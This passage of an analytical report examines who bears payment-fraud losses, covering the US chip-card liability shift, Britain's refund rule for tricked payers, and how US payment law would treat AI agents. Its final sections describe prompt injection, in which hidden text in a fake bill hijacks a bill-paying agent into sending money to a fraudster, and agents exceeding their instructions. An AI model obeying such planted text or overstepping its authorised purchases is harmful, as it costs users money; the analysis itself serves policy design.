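Moore's other two intermediary-pays crimes, phishing and identity theft, were not among IC3's ten most costly crimes in 2025, so each caused no more than $282 million in reported losses. All four together came to less than $1.4 billion, compared with $13.7 billion for the three victim-pays crimes in the table. But reported losses from card fraud and from non-delivery each rose by 62% in two years, while those from business email compromise barely changed. If criminals were steadily moving to crimes that banks don't pay for,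 one would expect losses from business email compromise to have grown faster than the other two.

The cash machine comparison covers a single crime, but there are no reliable totals for it. Moore reports totals, but the crimes are hard to compare with each other. Following one type of fraud before and after a change in who pays for it would provide stronger evidence.

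## Did moving card fraud losses to merchants make shops install chip readers?

Before October 2015, card issuers in the United States generally bore the losses when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. On 1 October, the American card networks began making the merchant pay if the genuine card had a chip and the merchant's terminal couldn't read it. This kind of rule change, called a liability shift, moves fraud losses from one party to another, often to the one lacking a specified security measure. No law required shops to buy chip readers, so the networks relied on the threat of losses to persuade them.

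Chips make cards much harder to copy. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can write it onto a blank card. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, so a copied code won't work again. But chip cards kept their stripes so they would work at older terminals. A criminal could still copy the stripe of a chip card and use the counterfeit wherever the terminal read only stripes.

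### Four combinations of card and terminal

Visa's merchant guide, *EMV Liability Shift*, explains who pays for counterfeit fraud in each case. EMV is the chip standard, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

| | Terminal reads only stripes | Terminal reads chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Card has only a stripe** | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |
| **Card has a chip** | Merchant pays | Issuer pays |

A merchant pays for counterfeit fraud only when it alone lacks chip technology. If it installs a reader, the issuer bears the loss from any fraud the reader fails to stop. Suppose a shop expects to lose $600 a year to counterfeit fraud and a reader would prevent $400 of that. The shop would pay up to $600 a year for the reader, because the issuer would bear the remaining $200. The rule could therefore lead merchants to buy readers that cost more than the fraud they prevent.

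Issuers had a similar reason to add chips, since they stopped paying for counterfeit fraud on their chip cards at shops without readers. As they issued more chip cards, shops without readers became liable for fraud on more of their sales. The number of Visa chip cards in the United States rose from 159 million in September 2015 to 521 million in June 2019, according to Visa (2019).

The rule did not apply to online payments. Visa's version also excluded fraud on lost and stolen cards, but Mastercard, American Express and Discover covered it. Petrol stations had until October 2017 to upgrade their pumps, and the networks later extended the deadline to October 2020.

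### How quickly shops bought readers

Few shops were ready in time. In September 2015, Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards, or about 9% of storefronts, assuming there were as many storefronts then as a year later. The table adds figures from Visa's updates of September 2016, March 2017, December 2017 and December 2018.

| Date | Locations accepting chip cards | Share of storefronts |
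|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | about 9% (estimate) |
| December 2015 | 766,000 | not given |
| September 2016 | 1.64 million | 36% |
| March 2017 | 2.02 million | 44% |
| December 2017 | 2.7 million | 59% |
| December 2018 | 3.1 million | 68% |
| June 2019 | 3.7 million | 80% |

The card networks had announced the liability shift in 2011 and 2012, but most merchants did little until just before or after they became responsible for the losses. The number of locations accepting chip cards then nearly doubled in three months. That timing suggests the rule mattered, but almost two-thirds of storefronts still couldn't take chip cards a year later.

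Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) explain in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* that part of the delay was outside merchants' control. A merchant that bought a reader could not use it for chip payments until it had passed certification, and remained liable for counterfeit fraud in the meantime. Small and medium-sized merchants in particular faced long waits, possibly because payment processors dealt with large customers first.

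Debit cards caused a separate problem because American rules require each one to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, but Visa and Mastercard held rights to the chip technology. They did not begin signing agreements to let rival debit networks use it until February 2014.

Visa responded to the certification delays by reducing merchants' liability until April 2018. From July 2016, issuers could not charge back counterfeit purchases under $25. From October 2016, they could charge back only ten counterfeit purchases per account and had to absorb any others. This helped merchants waiting for certification, but it also made delay cheaper for those that had not ordered a reader.

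Readers were expensive too. Dean (2015), in *What you will pay for a more secure credit card*, cited an estimate of $8.65 billion for the whole rollout and projected that it would reduce in-person fraud by $342 million to $797 million a year. At that rate, the savings would take more than ten years to cover the cost. Merchants would pay for much of the equipment, while issuers would gain most of the benefit. His projection used 2012 fraud figures, though, and in-person fraud was considerably higher by 2015.

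### What happened to merchants' losses

Hayashi and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Banks of Kansas City and Chicago collected data from payment processors for a year before the shift and the year just after it. The earlier sample, from October 2013 to September 2014, covers a little over 20% of signature-based Visa and Mastercard payments, meaning credit card payments and debit payments that traditionally relied on a signature. The later sample, from October 2015 to September 2016, covers about 30%.

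The measure for each period is the total fraud chargebacks merchants received, minus those they successfully disputed, divided by sales. It is expressed in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, or $1 for every $10,000 of sales.

Merchants' fraud loss rate on in-person payments rose more than sixfold, from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points. After the liability shift, the rate was 9.24 basis points on magnetic-stripe payments and about 0.02 on chip payments. At those rates, a shop would lose $924 on $1 million of magnetic-stripe sales and about $2 on the same amount of chip sales.

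These figures show who bore the losses much better than they show how much fraud took place. Merchants lost almost nothing on chip payments because issuers had to pay for fraud on them. Hayashi and colleagues also quote Federal Reserve estimates of total fraud, regardless of who bore the loss. In 2016, fraud on in-person credit card payments was 12.2 basis points with a chip and 16.0 with a stripe, while the debit card rates were 2.7 and 5.9. Chip payments were safer, but by much less than merchants' losses alone would suggest. Total fraud on stripe payments did not rise over the period, so the researchers attribute most of the increase in merchants' losses to the rule.

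Results varied widely by type of merchant. The table gives loss rates in basis points.

| Merchant type | In-person loss rate before | In-person loss rate after | Rate on stripe payments after | Chip share of in-person sales after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department, big-box and clothing stores | 1.41 | 17.18 | 25.43 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | 0.51 | 6.73 | 12.56 | 46% |
| Travel | 3.25 | 7.32 | 8.96 | 18% |
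| Petrol stations | 1.31 | 5.28 | 5.29 | 1% |
| Restaurants | 0.98 | 2.59 | 2.99 | 13% |

The two groups with the highest losses on stripe payments had also moved furthest towards chips. This fits the idea that merchants bought readers to avoid losses, but the move to chips could itself have caused part of the pattern. As more department stores installed readers, counterfeiters may have concentrated on the stores without them, which would raise the loss rate on the remaining stripe payments.

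Petrol stations offer a rough comparison because their pumps were not yet subject to the rule. They took only 1% of their sales by chip. Without the threat of liability, they seem to have had little reason to upgrade quickly, although pumps are probably also harder to upgrade than shop tills.

Their losses nevertheless quadrupled. Hayashi and colleagues think fraudsters may have attacked magnetic-stripe payments harder while they still could. The study's petrol station category includes service stations as well as automated pumps, but Visa's guide gave extra time only to the pumps. Some of the increase may therefore come from purchases inside the station, where the merchant was already liable.

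### Counterfeiting after the readers arrived

Visa's figures suggest that chip readers greatly reduced counterfeit card fraud. Between September 2015 and March 2019, the value of this fraud fell by 87% at merchants that had upgraded to chip readers and by 62% across all merchants.

Data from large debit card issuers are less encouraging. The Kansas City Fed calculated that counterfeit fraud on debit payments over Visa, Mastercard and similar networks fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person sales in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back to 9.1 by 2021. Over roughly the same period, chip payments grew from under 5% of in-person debit sales to nearly 90%. In Australia and France, the counterfeit rate in 2021 was around 0.1 basis points.

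Both sets of figures could be right, since Visa's include credit cards and end in 2019. But the debit figures show that counterfeiting can persist even when most payments use chips. Criminals copy card data by attaching devices called skimmers to cash machines and fuel pumps, then make counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. When the terminal can't read the chip, it may accept the stripe instead. The issuer generally bears the loss, so a merchant with a chip reader has little financial reason to refuse the stripe and risk losing a sale.

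Stolen cards also remained easy to use. Many countries introduced PINs along with chips, but American credit cards and much of the debit market kept signatures, which the major networks stopped requiring in 2018. Lost-or-stolen fraud on debit cards rose from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.8 in 2023 on Visa, Mastercard and similar networks, according to newer figures from the Kansas City Fed. Total in-person fraud on these networks was 14.2 basis points in 2023, compared with 5.1 on debit networks that traditionally use PINs and 0.7 on cards in the European Economic Area.

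### Did the fraud move online?

A chip doesn't protect a purchase in which the buyer only types in a card number. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, used a survey of card networks to estimate how fraud changed as chip payments spread. Remote payments in the table are mostly online but include telephone and mail orders.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
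| Chip share of in-person card payments, by value | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total fraud rate | 13.55 basis points | 13.46 basis points |

In-person fraud fell by $770 million and remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, leaving the total rate almost unchanged. This looks like displacement, in which criminals move to targets that a security measure does not protect. Online merchants already bore most fraud losses before 2015, so the liability shift gave them no new reason to guard against fraud, although it made them more attractive to criminals.

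Online fraud was already rising, though. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that the online fraud rate on debit payments over Visa, Mastercard and similar networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 basis points between 2013 and 2015, then by less than 2 basis points in the two years after the liability shift. Hayashi suggests that American fraudsters had less reason to move online because they could still use magnetic stripes and stolen cards in shops. American merchants and banks also had better defences against online fraud than those in other countries had when they introduced chips.

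The displacement of fraud is easier to see in other countries. Dean reports that online, telephone and mail-order fraud rose by 40% to 100% in the three years after Australia, Canada and Britain introduced chips. Online shopping was also growing, so chips can't account for all the increase. In Britain, between 2016 and 2025, losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million to £4.7 million, while losses from remote purchases barely changed, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

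### Why many online merchants declined a way to avoid losses

Card networks also offered online merchants a liability shift through 3-D Secure, a system in which the merchant asks the card's issuer to authenticate the buyer at checkout. The buyer may have to enter a one-time passcode or use a fingerprint. Merchants that skip the check usually bear the loss from a fraudulent payment, but if the buyer passes and the payment still turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer usually bears it.

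Many American merchants still chose to skip the check. Dean mentions that an extra step at checkout can indirectly reduce sales by leading honest customers to give up. In 2021, American merchants lost $13.40 per $10,000 of sales to online debit fraud on Visa, Mastercard and similar networks. A merchant that makes 10% profit on each sale would lose the same amount if the check drove away about 1.3% of its sales. A merchant that expected to lose more sales than that would rationally accept the fraud.

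That choice isn't necessarily bad for society. A merchant that bears both the fraud losses and the lost sales has good reason to compare them carefully. But it doesn't bear all the harm from fraud, since cardholders must still dispute payments and issuers must replace cards.

Since 2020, the European Union has legally required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments instead of leaving the decision to merchants. This means checking at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and possession of a phone. Online merchants commonly use 3-D Secure to comply. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require this check. Payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons too, so authentication probably explains only part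 of the gap.

Criminals have adapted to these checks as well. The European Banking Authority reports that they target payments exempt from strong authentication or manipulate customers into approving fraudulent ones. Losses on European cards rose by 29% in 2024, to €1.33 billion. In Britain, criminals trick people into revealing one-time passcodes, and UK Finance recorded almost 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025, more than ever before. But the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132 in ten years, so the checks do seem to limit what criminals get from each victim.

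### Who bears card fraud now

The latest official US figures, in the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, cover large debit card issuers in 2023. Total fraud was 17.6 basis points, up from 7.8 in 2011. Online and other remote payments made up 54.3% of losses, and counterfeit cards 17.5%.

Merchants bore 49.9% of all losses, up from 38.3% in 2011, while issuers' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the merchants' increase to the growth of online shopping, where they bore 65.1% of fraud losses. Cardholders' share rose from under 2% to 21.8%, although the 2015 rule did not change their liability. The Kansas City Fed suggests issuers may have become stricter about refunds or customers may be reporting fraud later, but nobody has established the cause.

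American shops installed chip readers, and the pattern of adoption suggests liability was a major reason. But the rule rewarded merchants for having one specified device, and criminals could still use damaged chips, stolen cards and online checkouts. A similar rule for AI agents would probably spread whatever safeguard it named, while attackers looked for payments the safeguard did not protect.

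## What happened when British payment firms had to refund tricked customers?

Since 7 October 2024, Britain's payments regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money. This is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the victim authorises the payment and pushes it to the fraudster. Firms already had to refund most unauthorised payments, meaning those the account holder did not consent to, but tricked customers had no equivalent right. The regulator did not name a device that firms could buy to escape liability, as American shops could by buying a chip reader to avoid liability for counterfeit cards.

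The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to study the results. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (July 2026) compares fraud at individual firms before and after the change. The cash machine disputes and the American chip card figures don't allow this comparison.

### Splitting the refund

The victim reports the scam to the sending firm, which must alert the receiving firm within two hours. The sending firm normally has five business days to refund the customer, and then collects half the refund from the receiving firm. The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. According to Ramsey's article for the consumer group Which?, *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. The lower limit still covers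 over 99% of refundable claims in full.

A firm can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent in one of four ways: ignoring a clear warning, reporting the scam late, withholding information the firm reasonably asked for, or refusing to involve the police. It can't refuse on these grounds, or deduct the excess, if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist.

The rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff. It covers transfers within Britain over Faster Payments, the near-instant system that most people use, and CHAPS, a system for large sums. It excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and ordinary disputes about goods. A payment counts as a scam only if a fraudster deceived a consumer, so it is unclear whether a payment made by a hijacked AI agent would qualify.

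Before 2024, refunds depended mainly on a voluntary code that many large banks had signed since 2019. In 2023, firms in the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost, while firms outside it refunded 17%, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee. The receiving firm generally paid nothing in either case. The table shows who would typically have paid for a £900 scam, assuming the sending firm accepted any claim and ignored the excess.

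| | Before, sending firm in the code | Before, sending firm outside the code | Since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending firm | £900 | £0 | £450 |
| Receiving firm | £0 | £0 | £450 |
| Customer | £0 | £900 | £0 |

Sending firms outside the code and receiving firms went from bearing none of the loss to bearing half. But a sending firm that already refunded its customers in full now pays half as much, so its incentive to stop outgoing fraud could have weakened, as Frontier Economics acknowledges in its technical report.

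### A rule with no comparison group

The regulator used its legal powers to collect monthly figures from 23 firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments. Frontier Economics also received 15 responses to a voluntary survey and carried out 25 interviews, 11 with payment firms and the rest with trade bodies, consumer groups, technology suppliers and organisations involved in enforcement or claims. Because firms may have started preparing as soon as the regulator settled the rule in December 2023, the evaluators used April to December 2023 as the baseline and treated the next nine months as a transition.

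After allowing for the usual summer peak, average monthly losses were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in the baseline, a fall of £73 million a year. Customers were also sending more money by bank transfer, so losses fell further as a share of the money sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. It rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value scams.

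These figures can't show how much of the fall the rule caused. The rule reached the whole market on the same day, so the evaluators couldn't compare firms under it with similar firms that were exempt. Other changes came at about the same time. On 30 October 2024, a new law gave firms longer to hold suspicious payments, and that month more firms had to start checking that a payee's name matched the account. Frontier Economics plays down the name checks because the largest banks had run them since 2020. It also points out that fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case £73 million would be an underestimate.

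To judge whether liability caused the falls in fraud, the evaluators looked partly at which firms had them. If it did, the firms with the most fraud should have improved most, because they had the most to lose. The table shows changes in fraud relative to the value of each firm's transfers.

| | Five firms with the highest earlier rates | Five firms with the lowest earlier rates |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money received | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by 23% at most |
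| Money sent by tricked customers | Fell by 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

This fits the theory, but part of the pattern would probably have appeared without the rule. Some of the firms with the highest fraud rates over any nine months will have had an unusually bad nine months, and their rates would tend to fall afterwards. Most of the firms with the highest rates were also outside the voluntary code, and some may have started with weak controls and been catching up with other firms. Still, the falls were large, and they occurred at both sending and receiving firms. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was at least partly responsible. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, was less careful when it announced the results and described the fall in the number of scams as "due to the policy".

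### What firms did differently

Firms' own accounts provide some evidence that the rule contributed to the fall. Frontier Economics sorted written answers from the 23 firms into categories and found that 20 had expanded their in-house monitoring of outgoing payments since April 2023. About 15 had changed the warnings they show customers, and many had replaced a single threshold for all large payments with warnings based on the type of scam and the customer's risk. Around 12 spoke to customers more often before releasing a payment, sometimes through specialist teams that try to counter the fraudster's influence over the victim. Eight had begun to pause high-risk payments.

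Firms receiving payments concentrated on mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on. They monitored incoming payments more closely, bought data on suspicious accounts from outside suppliers, and froze money sooner. Several tightened their checks on new customers to make it harder for fraudsters to open accounts.

The link to the rule is clearest for these incoming payments. Receiving firms had previously lost little when they missed a mule account and the money disappeared, but in 2024 they all became liable for half the refund. This gave even firms that had long refunded their own customers a new reason to look for mules. One of them told the evaluators that, without the rule, it would not have made major changes to its mule controls during another large project.

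Firms outside the code described bigger changes. At one, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls because of the prospect of refunds, and the firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". It brought in new detection models, held risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast, although comparing losses with a firm's own forecast can overstate the improvement. Firms that already gave refunds were more likely to say that the rule had sped up work they had planned. Many firms also mentioned customer trust and increasingly sophisticated scams.

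Publicity seems to have mattered much less than money. Since October 2023, the regulator has published fraud and refund rates for the 14 largest banking groups. Most interviewees didn't mention these rankings until the evaluators asked, and there was no clear sign that poorly ranked firms lost customers. Customers apparently didn't reward safer firms the way diners reward clean restaurants in Shavell's example.

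Some of the new controls would work better than others on payments made by AI agents. A warning or a phone call works by making a person reconsider, but an agent following hidden instructions may carry on. A check on the receiving account works equally well whether the fraudster deceived a person or hijacked an agent.

### Who gained, and what it cost

Refunds rose from 54% of APP losses to 65%, but there was less fraud to refund, so firms as a group paid out about as much as before. Customers therefore received the whole £73 million benefit. Of this, £39 million came from more generous refunds and £34 million from avoiding losses that firms would not have refunded under the old arrangements.

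Refund rates varied widely between firms. Those that had belonged to the code refunded between 48% and 94% of losses, and the others between 21% and 45%. The differences come partly from how firms record claims and how many of their claims fall outside the rule, but firms also apply the exceptions differently. The regulator has promised to consult on greater consistency before the end of 2026.

Firms' costs other than refunds rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. Most of this, £31 million to £42 million, went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting. The estimate is scaled up from the answers of 17 firms, which struggled to separate the cost of the rule from spending they would have made anyway. Most firms could absorb the cost, but at one, refunds alone rose by the equivalent of 2.6% of revenue.

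On Calabresi's test, the £73 million fall in losses outweighs these costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier Economics also considers two less certain effects. Scams that victims had not yet reported may have fallen too, which would add £18 million to the benefit. But losses to scams involving international transfers rose by £39 million, and the rule may have pushed fraudsters towards them. Counting both effects in full puts the result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

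### Why other figures show fraud rising

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported a 19% rise in APP losses for 2025, according to PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms*. This differs from the evaluators' finding mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, while the evaluators counted it when the victim sent the money. Suppose someone puts money into a fake investment in March 2024 and discovers the fraud 18 months later. If the firm closes the claim in 2025, UK Finance records the loss that year, even though the victim sent the money before the rule began.

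Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it. To keep their comparison consistent, the evaluators left out any scam that the victim took more than six months to report. Their 21% estimate is therefore weak evidence about investment fraud, the costliest type. Professional Adviser's *Advisers need 'robust' scam protections as investment fraud losses hit £221m* (2026) reports that losses to investment fraud rose by 40% in 2025, to £221 million.

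Separating investment fraud from the rest makes the trend clearer. The table uses UK Finance's half-year figures from PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The 2024 figures are calculated backwards from the percentage changes.

| First half of | Investment fraud | Other APP fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
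| 2024 | £63 million | £167 million | £230 million |
| 2025 | £98 million | £160 million | £258 million |
| 2026 | £126 million | £190 million | £316 million |

All of the 2025 increase came from investment fraud, while other APP fraud fell slightly, which supports the evaluators' explanation. The 2026 figures are harder to explain by delay alone, because about half the increase came from other types of APP fraud. Purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, made up 69% of cases, and victims tend to notice those quickly.

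UK Finance also counts international payments and scams on larger companies, so some of the increase may come from cases the rule doesn't cover. The regulator's count of refundable claims was fairly steady. Firms closed about 58,400 of these claims in the first quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. The evaluation's data end in September 2025, so nobody has yet established whether the early fall lasted.

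The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the refund rule's first 18 months, victims got back 88%, or £316 million, of the money lost in claims that firms judged eligible. Firms judged almost a third of the 438,300 claims ineligible, and the 88% figure excludes those.

| Source | Share refunded | Losses included |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator | 88% | Claims that firms judged refundable |
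| Frontier Economics | 65% | All confirmed APP fraud over Faster Payments, including some that the rule excludes |
| UK Finance, first half of 2026 | 65% | All APP fraud, including international payments and larger companies |

The regulator presents its 88% figure alongside UK Finance's 61% for 2024, an apparent improvement of 27 percentage points, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. Frontier Economics used the same definition before and after refunds became mandatory and found an improvement of 11 percentage points.

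### Did refunds make customers careless?

Frontier Economics found no evidence that refunds had created moral hazard among customers, which some banks had predicted. Firms refused about 3% of claims by value, and 4% by number, because the customer had not taken enough care. In the regulator's later data, the share was 2% in the first quarter of 2026, or around 1,700 claims.

Refusals are a poor measure of carelessness, though. Gross negligence is much more serious than an ordinary lapse, and firms told the evaluators that they struggled to use the exception even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm refused over a quarter of its claims for gross negligence, while others never did. If customers had become slightly less careful, the refusal rate might not have changed.

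A more convincing explanation is that few people knew about the rule. In a January 2025 survey of 1,509 people, only 24% were aware of it, and only half of scam victims had tried to get their money back. The rule can't make people less careful if they don't know about it, so the lack of moral hazard in the first year is unsurprising. But this also means that Britain's experience does not yet show how customers behave when they expect to be refunded.

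Even well-informed customers would still have some reasons to be careful. They can't be sure a claim will succeed, and 85% of victims in the same survey described long-term effects, such as distress or loss of trust, that a refund doesn't undo. The excess matters mainly for small scams. Figures in Business Quarter imply that the average purchase scam cost about £690 in the first half of 2026, so a victim who paid a £100 excess would bear about a seventh of that loss, compared with 1% of a £10,000 loss.

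False claims appeared to be rare. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they concluded that the customer had invented the scam. A few firms suspected that false claims were increasing but lacked the evidence to reject them. American banks had also seen few false claims involving cash machines.

### Fraud that the rule doesn't reach

In Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'*, Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, says the refund rule has helped victims but "has not reduced fraud itself". UK Finance argues that the stolen money reaches organised criminals even when victims are refunded.

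They are right that a refund takes nothing back from the thief, and sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims. But the rule also gives firms a reason to block fraudulent payments, and the evaluation, published after Krupena's comments, suggests that they blocked more. UK Finance's figures for 2025 are consistent with this for some crimes. Losses from fake invoices, from fraudsters posing as a company's chief executive, and from other impersonation scams fell to record lows, which UK Finance attributes to investment in prevention and customer education. But purchase, investment and romance scams, in which victims believe they are paying for something real or helping someone they know, caused record losses.

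There are also signs that fraud moved elsewhere, as there were when chip cards spread. Losses from international APP scams on personal accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the increase would offset over half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, but they were already rising before the regulator settled the rule. Most interviewees thought fraudsters had at least partly moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Some firms said the focus on APP fraud had drawn staff and money away from fighting other kinds of fraud, while others found their new systems helped against both.

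Many of those interviewed also complained that the rule gives only payment firms a financial incentive, although most scams begin elsewhere. Frontier Economics cites earlier data from the regulator showing that 69% of APP scams start on online platforms and account for 30% of losses, while 12% start with calls and texts and account for 31% of losses. The average scam that begins by phone therefore costs about six times as much as one that begins online. The evaluators did not compare the rule with alternatives such as charging platforms for fraud.

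UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute to refunds, which would benefit its member banks because they currently pay for them. Its argument still has some merit, because a platform can remove a fake advert before anyone sees it, while a bank sees only the resulting payments. Britain's Online Safety Act makes large platforms responsible for tackling scams, but Which? reports that enforcement of the Act's rules on fraudulent advertising will not begin until at least 2027.

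## Who pays under today's rules when an agent is hijacked?

If a hijacked agent sends money by bank transfer, the user will probably bear the loss, but the merchant often will if the agent buys something by card. Neither outcome is certain, because lawmakers wrote most payment rules for people who make each payment themselves or have another person do it. Liability usually depends on whether the account holder authorised the payment. In the invoice example, the owner authorised the agent but never chose to pay the fraudster.

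### American debit cards and bank transfers

Suppose an American household uses an agent to pay its bills, and hidden text in a fake electricity bill causes the agent to send $900 from the family's bank account to a fraudster. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E, govern debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer accounts. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for American retail banks, summarises the protections in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). A customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it bears at most $50 of the loss, and one who reports it later but within 60 days bears at most $500. The bank must refund the rest unless it can prove that the customer authorised the transfer.

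Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", such as a card or password, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If a father lends his daughter his debit card to buy $50 of groceries and she spends $500, he bears the loss.

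It is unclear whether this exclusion covers software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. But the deployer is an organisation, so a bank could argue that the family gave the access device to the deployer. The outcome depends on who legally initiated the transfer.

| Who initiated the transfer? | Is it unauthorised? | Who bears the $900? |
|---|---|---|
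| The user, with the agent as a tool | No | User |
| The deployer, to which the user gave access | No, because of the exclusion | User |
| The fraudster, by manipulating the agent | Yes | Bank, apart from up to $50 if the user reports it promptly |

The third answer suits a hijacking better than an ordinary mistake, because in a hijacking a stranger with no authority chose where the money went. The exclusion also doesn't apply when someone obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. But the fraudster in this example tricked an agent that already had the device, rather than obtaining it, and a court would have to decide whether the fraud exception covers that.

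Lawyers disagree about how settled the question is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" against the user, who is responsible after handing credentials to a third party, "human or AI". In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) warns banks that they may have to cover agents' errors. He suggests that a customer might claim the deployer obtained the card details by falsely implying that the agent would never make the disputed purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association takes no position, but asks specifically what happens if an attacker compromises the agent.

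Goodwin's view is persuasive for an agent that merely oversteps its instructions, a case that closely resembles that of the daughter with the debit card. It is less persuasive for a hijacking, which the firm's article does not discuss. The user still looks more likely to lose, because the bank has two arguments that the transfer was authorised and the user has one that it was not.

Liability may also depend on how the agent gets access. Some card networks now give agents single-purpose tokens instead of card details, as Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes. Regulation E defines an access device as something the consumer can use to make transfers. If only the agent can use a token, the user could argue that they never handed over an access device.

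Some payments may fall outside these rules. The Consumer Bankers Association expects agents to route some payments through new systems, including cryptocurrency, to avoid card fees, and it is doubtful whether Regulation E covers all such payments. A fraudster who controls an agent would have an even stronger reason to choose a payment method that nobody can reverse.

### American credit cards

Credit cards come under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which limit the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. The limit does not apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Actual authority comes from what the cardholder told the agent to do, and implied authority covers whatever the agent needs to do to carry out those instructions. It is hard to argue that either covers buying goods for a fraudster.

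Apparent authority is the bigger obstacle. It exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to act for them. A shop has grounds for that belief when it receives an order from a known agent, with a valid token that the cardholder set up. Goodwin's lawyers think the standard "arguably covers" an agent that exceeds its actual authority.

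The cardholder could reply that software can't have any authority. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, guests at its 2025 symposium on agent payments debated whether agency law applies to AI agents. The standard American summary of that law defines agency as a relationship that two persons agree to, and it isn't clear that a program can agree to anything. But this argument could backfire, because a court might then treat the agent as the cardholder's tool and its orders as the cardholder's own.

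American law already does something similar for contracts. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* directs developers to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form. The act allows "electronic agents" to make a binding contract even if no human reviewed what they did. That would help the shop show that it had a valid order, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss when a third party has tampered with the order.

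Courts have also looked at whether the cardholder gained from letting someone else use the account. In a Connecticut case that the Consumer Bankers Association cites, a man received $25 a month for doing so. The court held that he could not claim the use was unauthorised, even if a different person had made the purchases. An issuer might argue that a user who benefits from an agent every day is in a similar position, although a hijacked purchase brings the user nothing.

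A cardholder who loses the argument over authority can still dispute the charge under Regulation Z if they did not accept the goods or the merchant did not deliver them as agreed. If the shop sent the goods to the fraudster, the cardholder can truthfully say that nothing arrived. The shop can answer that it delivered to the address in the order. Goodwin's lawyers say the merchant bears the loss from such disputes in practice. Regulation E gives debit cardholders no equivalent right, though network rules give them some chargeback rights.

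The networks also promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised payments, which removes even the $50. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 article, the issuer can charge such a refund back to the merchant unless the merchant can show that the cardholder properly authorised the payment. The firm asks how a merchant could show this when an agent placed the order. It expects merchants without reliable proof to block agents with their existing bot-detection tools.

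Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to provide that proof through mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy. One mandate records the user's instruction and another the specific purchase. If the instruction was "buy two boxes of printer paper from our usual supplier" and the agent bought a laptop from a stranger, the records would show the mismatch but would not determine who pays for the laptop. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) likewise criticizes the protocol as no help once an agent has bought something the user didn't approve.

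### American business accounts

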